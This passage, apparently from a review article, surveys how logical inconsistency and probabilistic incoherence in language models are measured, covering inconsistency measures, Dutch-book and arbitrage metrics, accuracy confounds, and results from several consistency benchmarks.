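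He and colleagues also state that checking a whole set takes exponentially many queries in the worst case. Their paper doesn't prove this, and it can't be true for a checker that is reliable on sets of any size, because one query about the whole set would be enough. It is plausible for a checker that is reliable only on smaller sets. Suppose there are 30 statements and the checker can handle at most 15 at a time. A contradiction among exactly 15 statements could be in any of about 155 million subsets, and the evaluator might have to try them all.

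Even with a perfect consistency checker, listing every minimal inconsistent subset can take exponentially long because the number of subsets can grow exponentially. Suppose exactly ten people won a prize, but a model, asked about twenty people one at a time, says that each of them won. Any eleven of these answers contradict the fact that only ten people won, while any ten are consistent with it, so there are 167,960 minimal inconsistent subsets. Consistency benchmarks mostly avoid this problem by using only a few questions per set.

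### Inconsistency measures in logic

Logicians worked on grading inconsistency long before language models, mostly for databases and collections of rules. *On the measure of conflicts* (2014) recounts Anthony Hunter and Sébastien Konieczny's proposal to count minimal inconsistent subsets. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) lists several alternatives. The simplest, the *drastic measure*, is 1 for any inconsistent set and 0 otherwise, and set-level consistency is one minus its average over many sets. Another of the listed measures counts the statements that are part of at least one clash.

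A further measure also takes the size of each clash into account. If $\mathrm{MI}(K)$ is the collection of minimal inconsistent subsets of a set $K$, the usual formula is

$$I(K) = \sum_{M \in \mathrm{MI}(K)} \frac{1}{|M|},$$

where $|M|$ is the number of statements in $M$. The table applies these measures to three sets of answers. The last is the one in which $a$, $b$ and $c$ clash and so do $a$, $d$ and $e$.

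| Measure | A statement and its negation | The four robin answers | Two clashes that share $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic measure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimal inconsistent subsets | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, each divided by its size | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Answers involved in a clash | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewest answers to withdraw | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Which set is worst depends on the measure, because each one quantifies something different. The last row shows how much work a repair will take, which is the same for all three sets, and the row above it shows how many answers are under suspicion.

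An evaluator may also want to know which answer is most to blame. *Towards Inconsistency Measurement in Business Rule Bases* (2019) assigns blame among company rules using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among those who contributed to it. When the total is the number of minimal inconsistent subsets, each subset adds one unit of blame, split equally among its members. In the last set, $a$ gets 2/3 and the other four answers get 1/3 each. The robin answers get 1/4 each, so the denial gets no more blame than any of the premises.

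Researchers judge inconsistency measures by a list of requirements. *Measuring Inconsistency in Declarative Process Specifications* (2022) lists several, including that a measure must be zero only for consistent sets and that adding a statement must never lower it. Violation rates fail the second requirement. If a model breaks two of eight applicable constraints, asking it one more question can add a ninth constraint that it satisfies, and its rate falls from 25% to 22% although it has withdrawn none of its earlier answers. Violation rates are reasonable for comparing models on the same test, but not for judging whether one set of answers is becoming more inconsistent.

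Another requirement, *attenuation*, bears directly on easy and hard inferences. *Inconsistency Measures for Relational Databases* (2019) explains that it requires larger minimal inconsistent subsets to get smaller values. The reason, according to *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* (2015), is that a contradiction is more "obvious" when it takes fewer statements to produce. On this view, a model that affirms a statement and its negation (1/2) is more inconsistent than the model in the robin example (1/4).

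In other cases, however, the size of a clash is a poor guide to how obvious it is. Of the two models that affirm that 391 is prime, one has also affirmed that 17 × 23 = 391. If the rules of arithmetic count as fixed background, "391 is prime" is impossible on its own and forms a minimal inconsistent subset of size one. Both models therefore get a value of 1, the highest possible for a single clash. The measure depends on the number of statements in a clash, not the number of steps needed to find it, which is larger for the model that has not affirmed the factorization.

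### How much of the score is accuracy

Every contradiction includes at least one false answer, so less accurate models tend to contradict themselves more, even if nothing is especially wrong with how their beliefs fit together. The effect grows quickly with the size of the set. If a model gets each of $k$ answers right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets all of them right is

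$$p^k.$$

A model that is right 95% of the time answers every question correctly in 77% of sets of five and 60% of sets of ten. At 80% accuracy, the figures are 33% and 11%.

If errors are independent, $p^k$ is the expected score on a benchmark that requires every answer in a set to be correct, such as Gu and Chen's. On a benchmark that only requires the answers to be jointly possible, $p^k$ is the minimum expected score, because wrong answers can also be consistent with each other. For DeepSeek-R1's direct answers in the study by Salla and colleagues, this minimum is about 32% ($0.8^{5.1}$), but 56% of sets were consistent. The difference may be due to errors occurring together in the same sets or to wrong answers that happen to be compatible, and we can't tell which from these two numbers alone.

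Thomas and Thomas (2026) examined this problem in *FormInv*, a benchmark of theorems from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics. Nine models judged whether 50 theorems were true, each in its standard wording and in about six rewordings. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 86.0% of the individual statements correctly, and DeepSeek V3 judged 96.4% correctly. The gap was much wider when a model had to judge every version of a theorem correctly, with Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring 50% and DeepSeek V3 82%.

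Thomas and Thomas tested whether differences in accuracy alone could explain this 32-point gap. They shuffled each model's right and wrong marks at random across all the items and recomputed the scores, repeating this 10,000 times. Shuffling keeps a model's accuracy but removes any tendency for its errors to fall on the same theorem. The shuffled scores had a gap of 40 points, so differences in accuracy were enough to explain the real gap. The real scores were about nine points higher than the shuffled ones on average, because errors clustered on the same theorems and left more theorems without any error.

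They therefore proposed the *conditional inconsistency rate*:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{\text{theorems right in the standard wording but wrong in at least one rewording}}{\text{theorems right in the standard wording}}$$

This has the same form as the conditional violation rate. The standard wording supplies the condition, and the rewordings supply the conclusions. To compare models, Thomas and Thomas used the 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in the standard wording. DeepSeek V3 misjudged at least one rewording of 4.7% of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9%. On a larger set of theorems, the rates were 9.5% and 41.7%. Random variation does not explain Haiku's result, because when they sampled each answer eight times, it reliably gave the wrong verdict on some rewording of 35.4% of the theorems it judged correctly in the standard wording. Six other models had rates between 8%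 and 18%, too close together to rank.

Faulty rewordings might have caused some of the flips. Thomas and Thomas found that 7 of 15 rewordings of one type had changed the meaning, usually by turning a one-way claim into "if and only if". To look for such errors, they flagged rewordings that most of the models failed, and they excluded these from the rate.

They also claim that the $p^k$ objection cannot arise for their measure. That seems too strong, because a theorem counts against a model if even one of its rewordings fails, so adding rewordings gives it more chances to fail. With six independent rewordings, a rate of 41.9% requires a failure rate of only about 9% per rewording, and a rate of 4.7% requires less than 1%. Haiku is still much worse than DeepSeek V3, but the headline figure would change with three or twelve rewordings. More accurate models also tended to have lower rates (a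 rank correlation of −0.57), so the measure is not independent of accuracy.

FormInv tests whether a model recognises a statement when it is reworded, which takes little inference. To adapt it to cases like the robins, an evaluator could restrict the test to premises that every model affirms and count how often each model denies the conclusion. Here too, the evaluator could shuffle a model's answers to questions of the same kind at random between sets, then compare the violation rates before and after. Only a difference between the two rates would show how well the model's beliefs fit together, rather than how often it is right or answers yes.

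### Scores that "unknown" and uniform answers inflate

A model can avoid contradictions by answering "unknown". Salla and colleagues found almost no rise in such answers when their method made models more consistent, but this is hard to reconcile with their other figures. One variant of the method changes an answer to "unknown" whenever it causes a contradiction. For DeepSeek-R1, this raised the share of consistent sets from 62% to 92%. Fixing 30% of the sets requires changing at least one answer in each, or about 6% of all answers. Yet the share of "unknown" answers rose only from 18% to 19%, which is possible only if about as many other answers moved away from "unknown".

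Evaluators with an answer key can detect excessive caution by marking "unknown" wrong whenever the premises settle the question. Without a key, they should at least report how many questions the model answered and how many constraints applied. A violation rate of 0% is weak evidence of consistency if the model affirmed only three of a hundred conditions.

Forcing a model to choose between yes and no closes this loophole, but a model can still avoid most contradictions by saying yes to most questions. A model that ignored the questions and said yes at random 90% of the time would break only about 10% of simple implications, because it would affirm 90% of the conclusions, and a model that always said yes would break none.

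BeliefBank's rules about exclusive categories make it somewhat harder for a model to look consistent by always saying yes. If each of the 2,612 constraints applied once to the same animal, such a model would break 776 of them and have a consistency of about 70%. Macaw scored only slightly higher, at 72.5%, and it leaned towards yes. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. One of the false statements it accepted was "a poodle is a bathroom".

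A model that always answered no would violate no rules, since it would never affirm a condition. Kassner and colleagues included the backward rules to discourage this solution. These rules penalize the solver for denying "dog" while keeping "has a tail". But they too apply only when the model affirms something, so answering no to everything still satisfies every rule. Only the penalties for overriding the model's answers keep the solver from doing so.

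The theorems in FormInv are all true, so a model that always answered "true" would have a conditional inconsistency rate of zero. Thomas and Thomas therefore wrote a false counterpart to each of the 50 theorems, for example by dropping a necessary assumption. With true and false statements weighted equally, Haiku judged 89% of this mixed set correctly, while always answering "true" would have scored 50%. Rewording changed Haiku's answer at least once for 14.6% of the false statements it had first rejected, compared with 39.6% of the true statements it had first accepted.

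Pairing each statement with its negation is a more general safeguard. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, call a model consistent if its answers obey the rules for "not", "and" and "or". For example, it should affirm "p and q" exactly when it affirms p and affirms q. A model that always says yes, or always says no, passes every test of "and" and "or" but fails every test of "not", because it gives a statement and its negation the same answer.

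This works only if the second statement is the negation of the first. Ghosh and colleagues form negations by swapping in a wrong name. In their example, Llama 2 affirmed both that the Golden Globe for Best Director had honoured *Born on the Fourth of July* and that it had honoured *Chamada a Cobrar*. The second answer is false, but it does not contradict the first, because the award goes to a different film each year. Their test therefore counts a factual error as an inconsistency. An actual negation would have been "The award did not honour *Born on the Fourth of July*".

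## How is inconsistency measured when beliefs are probabilities?

Counting yes-or-no verdicts ignores how confident the model is in each one. Evaluators can account for confidence by using *credences*, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities from 0 to 1. Credences are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability and *incoherent* otherwise. They can be incoherent even when none is close to 0 or 1. For example, a model might give rain tomorrow a 45% chance and no rain a 40% chance, although the two should add up to 100%.

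### What logic requires of credences

If one statement entails another, the second is true whenever the first is, so it must be at least as probable. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives an example from football. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A lower figure is a mistake, and we can know this before the tournament starts.

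*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models against ten constraints of this kind. The table shows four of them. $P(B \mid A)$ is the credence in $B$ supposing that $A$ is true.

| Relation | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A) + P(\neg A) = 1$ |
| Implication ($A$ entails $B$) | $P(A) \le P(B)$ |
| Conjunction | $\max(P(A) + P(B) - 1,\ 0) \le P(A \wedge B) \le \min(P(A), P(B))$ |
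| Conditional probability | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \wedge B)$ |

The constraint on conjunctions allows a range of credences. If the credence in $A$ is 0.8 and the credence in $B$ is 0.7, the credence in "$A$ and $B$" can be at most 0.7, because the conjunction entails $B$. It must be at least 0.5, because $A$ is false with probability 0.2 and $B$ with probability 0.3, so the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.5.

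Bayes' rule follows from the last row. Swapping $A$ and $B$ in it shows that $P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$ also equals $P(A \wedge B)$. The two products are therefore equal, and dividing by $P(B)$ gives

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

### A bet that loses either way

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in $A$ and 0.4 in not-$A$. If credences are fair prices for bets, then 0.7 is a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if $A$ is true, and 0.4 for a bet that pays 1 if $A$ is false. Someone who buys both bets pays 1.10. Exactly one bet pays out, so the buyer gets 1 and loses 0.10 whether or not $A$ is true. If the credences added up to less than 1, the same person would lose by selling both bets.

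A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money in every possible outcome. Bruno de Finetti proved that credences in finitely many statements are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this theorem to test models without knowing which forecasts came true.

The argument doesn't depend on real money, so it holds even though language models don't bet and anyone offered such a pair of bets could decline. Andrews and Sarkar point out that nobody can trade on the forecasts they study, and they treat the profit purely as a measure of incoherence. The certain loss shows that the prices are wrong whatever the facts turn out to be.

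### Measuring the size of the failure

The loss of 0.10 depends on the stakes, since someone who bought a thousand such pairs would lose 100. A measure of incoherence therefore has to divide the guaranteed loss by the amount at stake. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, traces this approach to work by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane in 2002 and 2003. More than one denominator is reasonable. The two bets have stakes of 1 each, so the loss is 0.05 per unit staked, but 0.09 per unit paid.

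Andrews and Sarkar divide by the total stake. Let $p_i$ be the credence in statement $i$, and let $b_i$ be the stake that a trader puts on it, which is negative for a bet against the statement. In each possible situation $w$, let $w_i$ be 1 if statement $i$ is true and 0 if it is false. The trader's largest guaranteed profit is

$$\ell(p) = \max_{|b_1| + \dots + |b_n| \le 1} \ \min_{w} \ \sum_{i} b_i\,(w_i - p_i).$$

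The trader chooses the stakes that maximize the worst-case profit. In the example, this means betting half a unit against $A$ and half a unit against not-$A$, for a profit of 0.05.

Another measure is the distance from the credences to the nearest coherent ones. The nearest pair to 0.70 and 0.40 is 0.65 and 0.35, which changes each number by 0.05, the same as the trader's guaranteed profit per unit staked. Andrews and Sarkar review the proof that the two measures always agree if distance means the largest change to any single credence. Half of the proof is simple. If each credence is within 0.05 of its value in a coherent set, then someone who held the coherent set would expect the trader to make at most 0.05 per unit staked, so the trader can't be guaranteed more. The other half uses the minimax theorem from game theory to show that there is always a set of bets that guarantees the full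 amount.

The philosopher Julia Staffel has worked on why degrees of incoherence matter to a thinker who will never be perfectly coherent. Part of the answer is that becoming more coherent can help even if one never becomes fully coherent. Suppose we score the two credences by the sum of their squared errors. Moving from 0.70 and 0.40 to 0.65 and 0.35 lowers the total by 0.005 whether $A$ is true or false. Moving only to 0.67 and 0.37 lowers it by 0.0042 in either case. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier theorem to show that a correction of this kind improves accuracy in every possible situation, even if it enforces only some of the constraints.

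Guaranteed profit can also measure inconsistency in yes-or-no answers, if we treat them as credences of 1 and 0. In the robin example, a trader can bet a quarter of a unit against each of the three premises and a quarter for the conclusion, which guarantees a profit of 1/4. For a model that affirms both a statement and its negation, the guaranteed profit is 1/2. The logicians' measure gave the same values when it counted each minimal inconsistent subset as 1 divided by its size.

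The two models that affirm that 391 is prime both get the maximum value of 1 again. The trader in the definition knows every logical relation, and so exploits a subtle contradiction as easily as an obvious one. Dragonevskiy instead considers traders who can combine only a few statements at a time. This approach is related to logical induction, which evaluates credences by whether traders with limited computing power can exploit them.

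### Small probabilities and noise

Credences in a statement and its negation should sum to 1. Credences of 0.50 and 0.60 miss that total by 0.10, and so do credences of 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues consider it counterintuitive to treat these cases the same. In the second case, the credence in the negation is 0.01, but the credence in the statement implies it should be 0.11, a large difference for anyone insuring against the negation being true.

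Their *arbitrage metric* is more sensitive near 0 and 1. It assumes a market in which a trader who moves the price of a statement from $p_0$ to $p$ receives $\ln(p/p_0)$ if the statement is true and $\ln\big((1-p)/(1-p_0)\big)$ if it is false, where a negative amount is a loss. If a model has credence $p$ in a statement and $q$ in its negation, the largest guaranteed profit is

$$V = -2 \ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right).$$

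For 0.7 and 0.4, the two square roots are 0.648 and 0.346, which gives $V \approx 0.011$. The trader earns this by moving the prices to about 0.652 and 0.348. $V$ is 0.010 for 0.50 and 0.60, and 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if $V$ is 0.01 or more, so the running example narrowly fails.

Some violations are only noise. Suppose a coherent forecaster estimates an event's probability by simulating the future many times and reporting how often the event occurs. If the forecaster ran separate simulations for $A$ and for not-$A$, the two estimates would rarely add up to exactly 1. With a true probability of 65% and 100 simulations per question, the total would typically be off by about 0.07, so a gap of 0.10 would be unremarkable. With 1,000 simulations per question, the typical error would fall to about 0.02.

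Paleka and colleagues base a second metric on such a forecaster. It measures how many standard deviations a model's answers are from coherence, rescaled so that the number of simulations doesn't matter. Because of this rescaling, the metric doesn't show how noisy a particular model is, so an evaluator has to repeat the questions to find out.

### Tests on forecasts

Early tests on language models found incoherence even under favourable conditions. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models on consistent texts in an artificial language that described only how objects are ordered. The models' credences became coherent only after the models trained further on texts they had generated themselves. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 forecast sporting records that got worse in later years, which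 is impossible.

Paleka and colleagues ran a wider test on models from 2024. They generated groups of related forecasting questions and asked the models each question separately. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks, 27% of the implication checks and 24% of the conjunction checks.

Failure rates for different constraints are weak evidence of which inferences are easy for a model, because some constraints tolerate larger errors than others. Negation requires two probabilities to add up to exactly 1, so a small error in either direction can break it. Implication only requires the premise's probability to be no larger than the consequence's. If a model gives 0.3 to a premise and 0.6 to its consequence, both can be off by 0.1 without breaking the constraint. The o1-mini results therefore don't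 show that negation was hardest for that model.

Coherence was related to accuracy, but not reliably. Forecasters that did better on the conditional-probability check tended to have better Brier scores (the average squared error of a forecast), with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check. They also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove the arbitrage on a chosen constraint. This made it more consistent on that constraint but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other constraints.

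Andrews and Sarkar asked more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to forecast a stock's return the next day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 combinations of ranges (leaving out "none" and "any") in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, making Mistral's forecasts coherent would require changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points. The models' Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, though more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

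Checking all the answers together catches inconsistencies that pairwise checks miss. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to the next, and 0.8167 to the two combined, though the first two add up to 0.7833. A trader who stakes a third of a unit on each statement makes a guaranteed profit of 0.011. Unlike a violation rate, the guaranteed profit can't fall when the evaluator adds another question, because the trader can ignore the new bet.

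The incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B, the model used for these experiments, depended heavily on how the questions were asked. When the model saw all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. Some irrelevant notes from the user increased it, in the worst cases by about a factor of ten. One of the most harmful was "my gut says the probability is around 70%", probably because it pulls the model towards 70% for both an event and its opposite. Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, since 95% of the answers were the same in all five repetitions.

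Dragonevskiy gives a theoretical reason to expect differences between conversations. Suppose half of the writers in the training data assert $A$ and half deny it, and each writer is consistent. If those who assert $A$ wrote 70% of the formal texts and 30% of the informal ones, a model that predicts text perfectly will give $A$ a probability of 0.7 in a formal conversation and 0.3 in an informal one. A trader who buys the bet on $A$ at 0.3 and sells it at 0.7 makes 0.40 whether or not $A$ is true. More data would not remove this inconsistency. The model is arguably using style as evidence about the writer, which is reasonable when predicting text, but Dragonevskiy points out that the style of a user's question is no evidence about $A$.

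### Do a model's probabilities obey the axioms?

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared incoherence with noise directly. The study tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with its extended reasoning turned off. Each of the 160 short texts had exactly one correct label out of three. For each label, the researchers asked in separate questions whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

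Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1, but their sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.064. Li and colleagues repeated the questions and estimated that a coherent model with the same noise would be off by only 0.013. Most of the remaining error came from Jev systematically giving individual labels too much probability. Exactly one of the three labels is correct, so their probabilities should also add up to 1, but Jev's added up to 1.14 on average.

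The size and direction of Qwen's errors depended on how the researchers elicited its credences. When they used the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no", its average error was 0.293, and in 196 of 480 pairs it favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation. When they asked it to state a probability, its average error was 0.122 and it was more likely to favour "yes" for both. Wording may also explain part of the incoherence. Jev's answers to "not X" and "Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average, although both describe the same thing here.

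The study covers only one ordinary language model, and Li and colleagues cite other work in which GPT-5 followed the negation rule almost perfectly. They also note that a model could pass every test even if its answers carried no information about the text, by always giving 1/3 to each label and 2/3 to its negation.

### When larger models score lower

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, report that larger models can be less consistent. They tested pre-trained models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. One constraint was that if "dog" is an acceptable way to complete "A Golden Retriever is a ...", then "mammal" is too. They adjusted the probability of each word to allow for the number of plausible alternatives, then computed

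$$S = 1 - p_A(1 - p_B),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the adjusted probabilities of the premise and the conclusion. This is the probability that the implication holds if the two are independent. A model passes if $S$ is above 0.75, the value it would have if both probabilities were 0.5.

The pass rate of Google's Gemma 3 models fell from 79.7% for the version with 270 million parameters to 45.2% for the one with 12 billion. Llama and Qwen models showed similar declines. All of the models did badly on negation, with pass rates of 16–23%.

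A model can pass the implication test by giving the premise a low probability, but this does not seem to be the only reason the small models did well. The smallest Gemma model also did better on a more direct measure, giving the conclusion a higher probability than the premise in 64.7% of cases, compared with 30.1% for the 12-billion-parameter model.

A better explanation may be that the test partly measures word choice. People more often write that a golden retriever is a dog than that it is a mammal, and a larger model is better at predicting what people write. The adjustment can't correct for this. Both words complete the same sentence, so they get the same adjustment, and the more probable word still ranks higher. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Their result is better evidence about how well next-word probabilities measure credence than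 about what the models believe.

### How doubts add up

A valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is no greater than the sum of the probabilities that each one is. For premises $A_1, \dots, A_n$ that entail a conclusion $C$, coherence therefore requires

$$1 - P(C) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - P(A_i)\big).$$

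Dragonevskiy credits this result to Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams. If someone has a credence of 0.95 in each of ten premises, the doubts of 0.05 add up to 0.5, so coherence requires a credence of at least 0.5 in the conclusion. A lottery with twenty tickets and one winner shows that the credence can be this low. Each of the first ten tickets has a 95% chance of losing, but the chance that all ten lose is 50%. If the ten premises were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be about 60%.

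Inferring "all ten tickets lose" from "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on is very easy. Someone can therefore coherently doubt an obvious consequence of their beliefs if it depends on many uncertain premises. The same arithmetic underlies the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in a book but doubts that all of them are true. A long derivation, however, does not by itself justify doubt. A model that is certain of the rules of arithmetic is incoherent if it gives any credence to 391 being prime, however long it would take to find a factor. A score that measured difficulty by the number of premises would confuse how hard a conclusion is to derive with how much doubt the premises allow.

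The robin example may not be a contradiction if the model is unsure of the premises. If its credence in each of the three premises is 0.8, its credence in the conclusion only has to be at least 0.4, so 0.45 would be coherent. Yet a forced choice would turn these credences into three affirmations and a denial. If the model's credence in each premise is 0.95, its credence in the conclusion has to be at least 0.85, so a denial can't be coherent. An evaluator who has the credences can compute this minimum and penalise a model only for falling below it. With premises at 0.95 and the conclusion at 0.30, the shortfall is 0.55. The guaranteed profit per unit staked is a quarter of that, about 0.14, because the trader has to bet on all four statements.

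Richardson and colleagues' two-premise test of transitivity doesn't make this allowance. Suppose a model gives each premise a probability of 0.7 and the conclusion 0.5. These beliefs are coherent, because the conclusion only has to be at least 0.4. But the score is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.755$, which is below the pass mark of 0.875 for three statements. Some beliefs that fail this test may therefore be coherent but uncertain.

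Dragonevskiy also extends the result to models that are only approximately coherent. Suppose the credence in each step's conclusion can fall short of the required minimum by up to $\delta$, and each step adds up to $m$ new premises, each with a credence of at least $1 - \epsilon$. After $n$ steps from a starting statement $\psi_0$ to a conclusion $\psi_n$,

$$1 - P(\psi_n) \le \big(1 - P(\psi_0)\big) + n\,(m\epsilon + \delta).$$

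For example, suppose a five-step derivation starts from a statement with a credence of 0.99 and adds one premise of the same credence at each step. A perfectly coherent model must give the conclusion a credence of at least 0.94. If the model is allowed to fall short by 0.01 at each step, the minimum drops to 0.89. With this allowance, the number of steps matters even when the premises are certain, because errors too small to notice at each step can add up to a large one.

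## How often do current models contradict themselves, and on inferences of what difficulty?

Published contradiction rates range from around 1% to more than 50%, and much of this spread exists because the tests count different things. Most tests also combine easy and hard inferences in one score, so it takes some work to find out which kind models get wrong. The newest models in these studies are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from February 2026, so the rates may not hold for the models of autumn 2026.

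### Contradictions between separate answers

*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* presents ECF-Bench, the benchmark closest to the robin example. Its 3,200 groups of questions cover propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), membership of categories, and longer chains of inference. Seven models affirmed the premises but denied the conclusion at rates from 17% to 58%, depending on the depth of the reasoning and the logical structure. The abstract gives only the lowest and highest rates, not the depths or structures that produced them, so it doesn't show whether the models mostly denied easy consequences or hard ones. The only model it names, GPT-4 from March 2023, had a rate of 18.7%.

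Random errors would probably not produce rates this high. If the rate covers only groups whose premises the model affirmed, a model that made random errors on 5% of its answers would have a violation rate of about 5%, whether a group had two premises or ten. According to the abstract, even models with high accuracy on single questions had substantial violation rates. This suggests that the conclusions were harder for them than the premises.

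The main result of *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* is easier to explain away. Its benchmark, ConsistencyBench, has 1,904 questions in 493 sets, or 3.9 per set, covering six categories of formal and commonsense reasoning. A model might affirm a conditional but deny its contrapositive, or accept every link in a chain of reasoning but reject the conclusion. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did best, with 46.7% of sets consistent and 83.0% accuracy, ahead of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6.

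The abstract does not specify whether a set counts as consistent only when every answer is right, or whenever all the answers could be true together. If errors were independent, the score would be about 49% ($0.83^{3.9}$) under the first definition and at least 49% under the second. GPT-4.1 scored two points below 49%, which is within the margin of error for 493 sets. Under either definition, the result is no evidence that GPT-4.1's beliefs are less consistent than its error rate implies.

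The gap between accuracy and set-level consistency was 36 points for GPT-4.1 but reached 57 points among other models. If a model errs independently and equally often on every question, the gap for sets of this size can't exceed about 46 points, which it reaches when accuracy is 62%. A model with a larger gap must have its errors spread over more sets than chance would produce. This could happen if most sets contain one type of question that the model usually gets wrong, alongside several that it usually gets right.

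Salla and colleagues wrote 390 case files on topics such as scheduling, access control and diagnosis. They tested eight open-weight models and published full results for five. The table shows how those five did when they answered each question directly.

| Model | Released | Correct answers | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 80% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 79% | 55% |
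| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 78% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 76% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 74% | 46% |

The two columns rank the models identically, as expected, because misreadings of the file also count as inconsistencies on this benchmark. The exact figures may be unreliable, since another part of the paper gives different baseline figures for DeepSeek-R1 (68% correct answers and 62% consistent sets) without explaining the discrepancy.

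The rate of contradiction also varied with the kind of problem. Salla and colleagues found that while their repair method was running, new contradictions appeared at 12% of steps in problems about time and at 22% in problems where the file left some facts open. They did not break the results down by derivation length.

### Spotting a contradiction and listing what is possible

*LogiConBench* (2026) offers more control over difficulty. A program builds a network of statements linked by simple logical relations, such as "p and q" implying "p". It then picks two to five of the statements and translates them into English. In one task, the model is given a verdict of "true" or "false" for each statement and has to say whether the verdicts contradict each other. In another, it has to list every consistent combination of verdicts. For "it is raining" and "it is raining or snowing", three of the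 four combinations are consistent, because the first statement can't be true while the second is false.

*LogiConBench* reports that frontier models had already exceeded 95% accuracy on older datasets, including BeliefBank. On its own dataset, the strongest of the fourteen models mostly scored 85–95% on spotting contradictions. Listing all the possible combinations was much harder, and GPT-5 (August 2025) had the best average, at 34%. The table shows GPT-5's results when the prompt included three solved examples with their reasoning.

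| Statements | Combinations to consider | Contradictions judged correctly | All possible combinations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 93% | 41% |
| 3 | 8 | 92% | 51% |
| 4 | 16 | 93% | 30% |
| 5 | 32 | 90% | 16% |

The last column falls sharply, but GPT-5's individual judgements need not have become any worse. Each extra statement doubles the number of combinations, and one mistake makes the whole list wrong. With four combinations, a model that judged each one correctly 80% of the time would get a perfect list 41% of the time. With 32 combinations, a model that was right 94% of the time would get a perfect list in only about 14% of cases.

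With two statements, if GPT-5 judged 93% of single combinations correctly and its errors were independent, it should have listed all four combinations without a mistake about 75% of the time, but it did so only 41% of the time. *LogiConBench* reports that models left out combinations, repeated them, or gave an intermediate result as the final answer. The listing task therefore partly measures whether a model can search systematically and write down the results. Grok 4 Fast, from September 2025, put at most 55% of its lists in the required format under the same conditions, so its low score is weak evidence about its logic.

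Both tasks also give the model the statements and test whether it can tell what is compatible with them. Its score may therefore not reflect how often its own beliefs, such as those about robins, contradict each other.

### More steps

*LogiConBench* measures the number of steps by the length of the path connecting the chosen statements in the network. On problems with short paths, GPT-5's score for listing combinations rose from 34% to 58%, and Grok 4 Fast's rose from 12% to 31%. Problems with long paths may be harder because they require longer derivations. They may also have more combinations to list, because statements far apart in the network constrain each other less, as the paper notes.

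Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) varied the number of steps more cleanly in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. They described 20 points on a fictional map and asked models for the direction between each pair. They gave the positions as coordinates, as distances from one central point, or as distances from each point to the next. A model given coordinates can compare two numbers, but a model given distances between neighbouring points may have to add up 19 of them to compare the first point with the last. The table shows the error rates for east and west.

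| Model | Released | Coordinates | Distances from the centre | Distances between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 72.7% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Lin and colleagues compared the answers with the positions they had supplied, so these are plain error rates. GPT-4o's 72.7% is worse than a coin flip, so something other than ordinary slips must have contributed, perhaps a systematic mistake or a scoring problem. The other models' results still show that a longer derivation can cause errors even when all the facts are in the prompt. But o4-mini never confused east and west and had an error rate of about 3% between north and south, so by 2025 at least one model could handle chains of this length with few errors.

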